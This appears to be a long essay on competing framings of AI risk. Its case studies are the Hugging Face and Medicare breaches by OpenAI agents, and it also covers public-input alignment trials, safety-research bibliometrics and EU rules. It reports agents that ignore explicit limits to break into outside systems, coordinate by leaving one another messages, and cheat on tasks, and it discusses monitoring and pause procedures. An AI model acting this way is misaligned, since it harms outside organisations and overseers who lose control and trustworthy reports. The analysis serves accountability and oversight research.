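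The people deciding whether to stop the run were not the people it endangered. Suppose that stopping a test costs a company 1, while continuing carries a 5% chance of a breach that would cost the company 10 and outsiders 100. The company's own expected loss from continuing is only 0.5, so it continues if it ignores outsiders. But the total expected loss is 5.5, so it should stop. These figures are invented, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows that its on-call staff reasoned this way. They may have misjudged the danger. But a company that bears only a small part of the cost of its mistakes has less reason to train and equip staff to avoid them.

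Hugging Face had to rebuild its compromised machines and replace its credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the company had trouble getting help from commercial AI models because their guardrails couldn't tell its incident responders from attackers. It used a Chinese model on its own hardware instead to reconstruct about 17,600 events. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards for its own agents, while the people cleaning up after them had to work around the same kind of restriction. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, afterwards said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

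### What OpenAI changed

Two of OpenAI's remedies, training models to stay within limits and changing how staff respond to alerts, correspond to the two framings. Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If they can't conclusively rule out a problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. This reverses the default that apparently applied on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop.

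An hour would have been fast enough in July, because the agents took more than 11 hours to get from their first look inside a Hugging Face server to running commands on one. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI worked this out after it knew what to look for, and staff who received an alert on 27 June did not stop the run. The monitoring helps only if OpenAI follows the new rule about pausing even when a pause is expensive.

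OpenAI also reports that, in early experiments, models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tests less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. If the same reduction had applied in July, about 7 agents would have attacked instead of 700. That would have mattered a great deal, although the attack grew from discoveries that a few agents passed on to hundreds of others.

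OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The incident was certainly unusual in scale, but not in how the agents behaved. OpenAI's chronology describes agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet in May, and another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June.

### Who could investigate what

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which is more access than outsiders usually get, but it also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were.

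The independent evidence about this incident is therefore mostly about machines. The public has to rely on the company's own account of its decisions of 27 June and 7 July. Someone who read only the independent report could easily conclude that the problem was badly behaved agents, because the investigators had permission to answer only questions about the agents' behaviour.

The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the rest. They said it made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked that independent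 investigators get much broader access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models and examine their training data.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, nearly a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. Then, early on 19 June Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published on 1 December, reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that a minister had released to parliament.

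| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June – 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August – 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 – 19 September | 9 |

Only the first delay came from the difficulty of detecting what a machine had done. OpenAI found the break-in during a review of billions of past training and test runs. The other 38 days, about 41% of the total, passed after the company knew about it. OpenAI then emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They spent several more days confirming the flaw before the news reached the top of the government.

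Better alignment research might have prevented the break-in, but it wouldn't have made anyone send the email sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and how it had responded. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, which he said had allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports. Monitoring and a new routine seem to have cut the delay from months to days. But the agent in the second case still got in, and faster notice limits the damage only if it takes longer than two days to occur.

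The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government thought it had not. The portal held statistics, so there was less to expose. Public servants checked and repaired the system. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

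The government also commissioned a review of the case and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The public can read the recommendations, but can learn what officials think went wrong only from the tabled emails.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

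On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, adds that one model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests.

A model can cause harm by obeying its instructions if a test is misconfigured. If engineers tell it to attack a practice target but leave it connected to real ones, it may attack a stranger even if it is perfectly aligned with the instruction. A model that stopped when its target looked real might avoid this, which is a practical argument for Russell's idea that machines should stay uncertain about what people want. The more direct remedy is for someone other than the engineer who set up the test to check the connections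 before it runs.

These are the cases side by side:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the instructions | Agents ignored an explicit limit and attacked an outside company | The agent broke in after failing to get data elsewhere | Models reached real organisations during tests |
| The organisation's mistake | It rewarded cheating in training, used impossible tasks and continued after warnings | It noticed late, waited to tell the government and used a public inbox | It set the tests up wrongly |
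| Delay | 23 days from the June alert to discovery | 83 days from break-in to email | More than three months between the first breaches and disclosure |
| Who bore the cost | Hugging Face and other outside companies or their users | Australian public servants | Three organisations and the owners of 15 systems |

Wiener's framing accounts for most of the first row and part of the second. It explains why capable agents found harmful means to an end, and why good instructions weren't enough to stop them. It also leads investigators to ask how quickly an overseer can understand what is happening. The social-shaping framing accounts for the last row, since none of the people who bore the consequences had any say in whether the tests took place. It is less useful for explaining why an agent would attack a company over a test score.

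Explaining the delays requires both approaches. In Leveson's terms, reports moved up the hierarchy at OpenAI, but the people higher up misunderstood what was happening below them. The combined approach describes this best, and applying it would have pointed to a simple improvement, a rule about who must stop a test and when. However, its supporters can't claim to have predicted any of the incidents.

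### When is it cheating?

Engineers can't reward the right behaviour unless they can tell it from cheating, and METR had trouble doing this even when it was only measuring models. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

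Suppose a model attempts a long task 20 times, succeeding honestly in 8 attempts, cheating in 6 and failing in 6. If cheats count as failures, the success rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. If the evaluator excludes them, it is 8 out of 14, or 57%. If they count as successes, it is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The task is beyond the model's horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two. When this happens on many tasks, the horizon estimates differ widely.

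The higher figures are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that long, and it says its current tasks can't give trustworthy values above 16 hours. The spread is still good evidence about specification, because the model did the same work in all three calculations and a decision about what to count made the highest value about 24 times the lowest.

OpenAI met the same difficulty in training. It notes that people often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. A programmer who asks for faster software will be pleased if the agent discovers that half the calculation is unnecessary, but not if it finds the expected answer and prints it. Measuring the software's speed can't distinguish these two cases, so someone has to decide what the task was for.

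### Counting incidents

A handful of cases can't show whether machines more often do harm by departing from their instructions or by following them, though in theory a large enough collection of incidents could. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These are useful evidence that the events of July were not isolated, but they can't show which kind of harm is more common, because METR was looking for machines that misbehave. Its list would exclude, for example, a landlord's program that turns people away exactly as he wishes.

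Wider collections, such as the public AI Incident Database, also include misuse by criminals and harm from systems that work as intended. They depend largely on press reports, so they contain what journalists hear about and find interesting. An AI agent that breaks into a government website gets international coverage, but these collections can miss the case of a rejected tenant who doesn't know that a program was involved.

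Reporting bias can make the smaller problem look like the larger one. Suppose that in one year AI systems cause 100 serious malfunctions and 1,000 equally serious harms while doing what their owners want. If half the malfunctions become public but only 3% of the other harms do, the database will contain 50 malfunctions and 30 harms from intended use.

Malfunctions can also stay hidden. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it searched its old records after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of records after the same attack, and its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry in October that the company had found no similar cases on Australian sites. If nobody at a company looks, its agents' break-ins may never be counted. A rise in reported incidents can therefore mean that machines are behaving worse or that companies are searching harder.

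Even with complete records, analysts could disagree about how to classify an incident. OpenAI intended its agents to attack software, so one analyst could file the Hugging Face case under intended use. Another could call it a malfunction because the agents ignored their limits, and a third could call it human error because of the decision on 27 June. If a database allows only one label per incident, its classifications will reflect whichever framing its staff prefer.

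Entries also differ enormously in size. The Dutch benefits scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the Medicare break-in exposed some files of statistics, but each counts as one incident. Counting people harmed instead would give much more weight to systems that did what officials wanted. Neither method gives any weight to disasters that haven't happened yet, which are what worry most defenders of Wiener's framing.

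## Who decides the purpose: experiments with public input

Wiener wanted people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, and his critics ask whose purpose that is. Since 2023, AI companies and university researchers have put this question to members of the public in trials. Three things determine whether the public decided anything: whether participants could change the question or only answer it, whether the developer had to accept the result, and whether a model then behaved differently.

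### Letting the public write the rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, or constitution. The model revises its own answers to fit the principles and then judges pairs of answers by them, and those judgements are used in further training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, drew up a second list from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. The team left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had problems with its data. On an online platform called Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes,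 they could add their own statements for others to vote on.

Participants could therefore change the question, within limits. They submitted 1,127 statements, but the researchers kept only 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. They rejected as irrelevant a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because no list of principles could give the model the means to do so. Some participants may have cared more about what the product should be able to do, but the trial covered only the principles.

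To choose among the 275 statements, software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.57 and fail despite its large majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", but a bare majority was not enough to get a statement into this constitution. The scoring protects minorities, though it also tends to exclude divisive statements.

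The researchers set the cut-off at the public's top 95 ideas to keep the list comparable with Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. About half the ideas overlapped. The public list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

### Why collecting views doesn't settle a purpose

People agree more easily that a chatbot should be honest than on how it should answer a question about abortion. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied reactions to particular answers. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about local controversies. Up to four models replied to each opening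 message, and the participant rated each reply on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

The rankings depended on who rated the models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, while a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choice tended to suit the whole population better on average than the choice of a representative group, but it suited non-white people worse.

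The most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others, but it could still have beaten each of the others most of the time in a one-on-one comparison. Suppose each model has a weight, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that weight. A model with a weight of 2.45, facing three rivals with a weight of 1 each, would be the first choice 45% of the time but would beat any one of them 71% of the time.

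In other cases, no option wins all its two-way contests. The majorities among the three tenants ran in a circle, as Condorcet showed they could, and the same can happen with policies for a chatbot. Suppose a user asks whether abortion is wrong, and three voters rank the ways a model might respond:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | Summarise both sides | Give an opinion |
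| 2 | Summarise both sides | Give an opinion | Refuse |
| 3 | Give an opinion | Refuse | Summarise both sides |

Each ranking is reasonable. The third voter, for example, wants a straight answer but would rather get no answer than a falsely balanced summary. But two of the three voters prefer refusing to summarising, two prefer summarising to giving an opinion, and two prefer giving an opinion to refusing. If the company holds two votes in a row, the policy left out of the first vote always wins the second, so the company can decide the result by choosing the order. If refusing faces summarising first, for instance, refusing wins and then loses to giving an opinion.

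A larger survey wouldn't help, because 3,000 people divided equally among these rankings would produce the same circle. The off-switch game avoids the problem only because it has a single human. Collective Constitutional AI avoided it by asking people to accept or reject each statement separately, so nobody had to rank them. But people can support both free speech and avoiding offence, which sometimes conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

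Discussion can sometimes break the circle. If someone persuades the third voter that a summary is better than silence, summarising beats both alternatives. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) studied whether AI could help groups reach agreement. The system it tested, built at Google DeepMind, is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free discussion.

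Tessler and colleagues asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom to write down their opinions on a social or political question. A language model drafted several group statements and predicted how each member would rank them, and the system picked a winner using a voting rule designed to cope with circular majorities. Members then criticised the statement and the system revised it. The researchers report that their 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in about 56% of comparisons, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas people who only read one another's opinions moved no closer together.

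The researchers chose the questions, and no government or company had promised to act on the answers. They also trained the machine to maximise approval, and a statement can win approval by leaving out whatever the group disagreed about. The high ratings for informativeness count against this explanation, but they came from the people whose approval the machine was trained to win. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. People who negotiate a statement themselves may learn how to deal with their opponents, and the researchers did not set out to measure that.

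### Who has the last word

OpenAI's 2025 trial concerned its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its commercial models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts OpenAI selected, mostly on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not have to read the Spec. OpenAI also had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

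OpenAI had already trained that model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from its training rather than from the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers turned these disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI decided internally what to do with them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted OpenAI to allow more political content tailored to particular people, but it refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed letting adults generate erotica, which participants supported,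 until it had done more research and product work. Less than two months later, OpenAI's chief executive announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The public's answers hadn't changed in the meantime, so the timing depended on the company.

OpenAI had a good reason not to follow the majority on every question. Someone who judges a single political message can't see what millions of tailored messages might do to an election, and participants who approved of erotica hadn't weighed it against children's safety. But OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals to check that it had understood their views. Participants gave advice on questions the company had chosen, and the company was free to ignore it.

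Anthropic had no obligation to use the public constitution either. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from that research, about respecting disability rights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that although major companies have clearly explored efforts to make alignment more democratic, these efforts "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted".

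In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation. On its middle rungs, which she called tokenism, people in power consult citizens but don't have to act on what they hear. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) applies her ladder to AI and proposes a public constitution for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. It also criticises Claude's current constitution, whose main author is the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell. In the 2023 version, Anthropic drew on outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while in the current one it makes its own arguments for Claude's values. Beltoft and colleagues think this change makes the constitution illegitimate because it weakens the link to the people who use Claude. But those people hadn't chosen Apple's terms of service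 as a source of values, so the earlier version didn't have their consent either.

Under the Danish proposal, any citizen could suggest a provision or challenge an existing one, and a committee of developers and randomly selected citizens would decide. If a disagreement persisted after discussion and reflected people's different social positions, the committee would mark the provision as contested and print the minority's version beside the main one. This is a more honest response to a circular majority than declaring a winner. But someone still has to decide what the model does when a user asks about a contested subject, and Beltoft and colleagues leave that to the people who train and deploy it.

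Beltoft and colleagues have so far tested the process only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of whom were developers. The process reliably kept most harmful provisions out of the constitution until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, it worked no matter how many citizens were malicious, although they concede that this leaves citizens with less real power.

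The simulation assumed that no developer was malicious, and a short calculation shows how much depends on this. Honest members vote for a harmful provision by mistake 15% of the time, and malicious ones vote for it 95% of the time. If all 25 citizens on the committee are malicious and all 25 developers are honest, a harmful provision can expect

25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5 votes,

and 25 votes are enough to pass it. The sum is the same if the developers are malicious and the citizens honest. The simulation therefore supports giving most seats to trustworthy people, but it can't show that developers are the trustworthy ones, which is what critics of the companies doubt.

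### From a chosen rule to a model's behaviour

Huang and colleagues went further than the researchers in the other trials by training a model on the public constitution. They trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seeds. The two models answered 85.6% and 85.2% of school mathematics questions correctly, and people who tried both found little difference in how helpful they were. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It was also more willing to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute, such as whether the moon landing was faked.

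On political questions, however, the model whose rules Americans had helped to write gave answers less like Americans' own opinions than the other model did. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model with public input more often declined to give an opinion.

The experiment compared two texts, and the public's text changed the model's behaviour. But the training would have produced the same model if an Anthropic employee had written the same sentences. The case for public authorship therefore has to rest on people's right to take part, or on evidence that they think of things the company misses, such as accessibility.

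The researchers also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with its own rules. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that its models followed the Spec better than they had the previous May but that there was still "significant room for growth".

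A successor from January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), may make this easier to measure. It combines contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria drawn from participants, so researchers can see why people preferred an answer as well as which one they chose. The resulting scores predicted rankings that had not been used to produce them, and showed differences between models in the GPT-5 family. OpenAI could compare these scores before and after a change to its Spec to test whether its models had moved closer to what people wanted.

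| Trial | Could the public change the question? | Was a developer bound by the result? | Did a model's behaviour change measurably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Partly, by adding statements that researchers then filtered | No | Yes, including lower bias scores |
| PRISM | Partly, by choosing topics | No | The researchers trained no model |
| Habermas Machine | No | No | The trial measured people's views instead |
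| OpenAI's 2025 trial | No | No | OpenAI reported no test |

The "yes" in the last column gives some support to each side of the framing dispute. The same training method produced equally capable models from both constitutions, so someone had to choose between them on non-technical grounds. But training still has to make a model follow the chosen rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke clear written limits, probably because OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour. A constitution with unanimous public support could fail in the same way.

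Wiener wanted people to keep checking a machine's results, but the researchers in the four trials never took a finished model back to the participants to ask whether it was what they had meant.

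## How the choice of framing affects research, public concern and law

Engineers who train a chatbot to avoid abusive language can check their work by measuring how much abuse remains. Silva and Oduro's preprint *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites studies that looked instead at who was affected, and found that such training and filters harm people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 10% of those in African American English, and that one harmless message in twenty is in African American English. The overall error rate is then 2.4%, which will probably satisfy an engineer who looks only at that figure. Someone who asks who is harmed will compare the two groups and find that the error rate is five times as high for African American English.

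A framing can therefore change what a researcher measures. It is harder to show that this happens across a whole field, but several studies have looked for signs of it by counting papers and co-authors.

### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) questioned the common view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, meaning threats to human survival. On 1 November 2023, they searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, read the resulting 2,783 candidates and kept 383.

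Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or unusual data that make a model fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as machines resisting correction or tampering with their own rewards, and included a few papers on existential risk. They conclude that most safety research extends ordinary safety engineering, and that tying the field to existential risk may put off people who would otherwise contribute.

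This result comes partly from their search terms. "Robust" is a standard word for methods that tolerate bad data, so searching for it is bound to find papers about bad data. They reduced the problem by discarding papers that gave no clear safety motive, but they also left out most company research and online forums, where people often discuss loss of control.

Silva used a narrower definition of safety research and got a different result. Silva used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers counted as safety research if they dealt with misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Papers on the robustness of ordinary models went into a separate class. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, and overtook ethics, which grew from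 318 papers to 1,213.

Ethics research nearly quadrupled over those years and its share stayed at 5–7%, so the growth of safety research evidently didn't shrink it. But its share fell to 4.2% at the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences, and it might have grown faster without competition from safety research.

The two fields also rely on different evidence. Automated measurements appear in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers and about 10% of ethics papers study people. Harm to people or social groups is mentioned in 11% of safety abstracts and 78% of ethics abstracts.

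Some of this contrast comes from the sorting rules, which classified most work on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and offers other measures as a check, including the finding that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. That finding isn't an independent check, because the rules had already classified most papers on racial bias as ethics. The vocabulary of the abstracts is better evidence, since the model recorded it separately. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the language of safety.

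Only 28 papers in the same data, or 1.3% of the safety total, dealt mainly with controlling untrusted models, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so the data don't support the idea that safety researchers mostly study machine takeovers. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Much of this work still follows Wiener, who wanted overseers to understand their machines and choose the right purpose. The count omits workshops, preprints and company reports, where research on catastrophic risks may be more common.

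### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers. They selected 6,442 of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, filtering first with lists of safety and ethics terms and then with a language model. They classed a paper as safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, as ethics if all came from the ethics list, and as mixed otherwise. They classed authors in the same way, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

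Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but lowers the figure for each field. For every 100 such collaborations, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83%, stayed within one field. If these researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have done so.

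The separation is therefore large, but this calculation has no separate category for links to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The headline figure apparently omits these authors or assigns them to one side, although they are the most likely to connect the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. Of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, 58.0% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration seems to come from a few people having very many co-authors, regardless of how the network is divided. Clearer evidence of a divide is that chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

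| Study | Sample | What counted as safety | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 papers, search closed in 2023 | Broad, including robustness to bad data | Most work concerns problems of current systems |
| Silva | 69,290 papers, 2020–2025 | Narrow, centred on highly capable systems | Safety overtook ethics but seldom mentions harm to people |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 papers, 2020–2025 | Papers that used only terms from a safety list | 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field |

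Co-author data can't show whether researchers read one another's work or borrow its methods. Citations would capture some of that, but people also cite papers to criticise them or out of courtesy. Neither kind of data explains what keeps the groups apart. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. If so, a shared conference might do more to bring the groups together than a change of framing. None of these studies included an experiment to test whether a framing changes which projects researchers choose. A funder could run one by sending out two versions of the same call for proposals, one about controlling AI and one about the people it affects, and comparing the replies.

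### Does fear of extinction distract the public?

Critics of the control framing often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in *Nature* that made this complaint in 2023, when the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers.

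Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

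Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If it also distracted them from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

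| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that a difference this large would seldom arise by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses. Without the adjustment, the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false alarms even if nothing had any effect. Only one of the seven results points towards distraction, but it narrowly missed the threshold and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present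 harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on opinion, but it doesn't rule out a small one. It also can't show the effect of years of news coverage, because participants saw only five headlines in one sitting.

The experiments also measured how participants rated dangers, and a participant can raise her rating of every danger at once. A parliamentary committee with ten hearings for AI can't add three on extinction without taking three from other subjects. If it had planned two hearings on extinction and eight on present harms, it would now hold five of each. But if alarm about extinction persuaded parliament to double the committee's time, it could hold twelve of its twenty hearings on present harms, which is more than the original eight even though their share would have fallen from 80% to 60%. To test for distraction among policymakers, researchers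 would have to follow budgets and agendas and compare them with what would probably have happened otherwise.

Warnings about extinction may not lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships or poor mental health raise more concern. If they are right, even people who care mainly about loss of control may do better to talk to the public about these harms.

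### What official definitions make people do

According to Chin and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes loss of control as AI operating outside human control. Dobbe criticised its predecessor for its narrow idea of a system. The 2025 edition had a section on bias, so Roytburg and Miller overstate their case when they complain that such reports largely neglect bias and fairness. The report summarises evidence for governments and doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

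The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", and companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to Wiener's warning. Under the code, before a company releases such a model in the EU, it must write scenarios of how people could lose control of it, test the model, estimate the risk, and decide whether that risk is acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

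The company must also estimate when it will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk. According to the law firm BCLP, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI took much longer than five days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in, although no European deadline applied in that case.

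Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the others as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which of these to pursue. Early drafts had put infringement of fundamental rights on the main list, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International still gave fundamental rights and loss of control as examples of the risks that companies must assess.

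This change is some of the best evidence that definitions matter, because it altered what a company must always check. A theory of AI risk may not have caused it, since lobbying or the difficulty of testing for rights violations could have. Company policies vary in a similar way. Silva notes that most have no threshold for racial harm, but that Nvidia's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and requires an ethics committee to review such cases.

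Few companies have to follow these rules. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting wrote that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to them. The safety chapter covers models, but not the systems that other organisations build with them. A tax office that uses a model to look for fraud, for example, falls under the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses.

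| | Danger it describes | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | AI operating outside human control, among other risks | Nobody | Nothing, though governments may use the evidence |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, among other risks | A few developers that sign the code | Assess the model, add safeguards, report to the AI Office |
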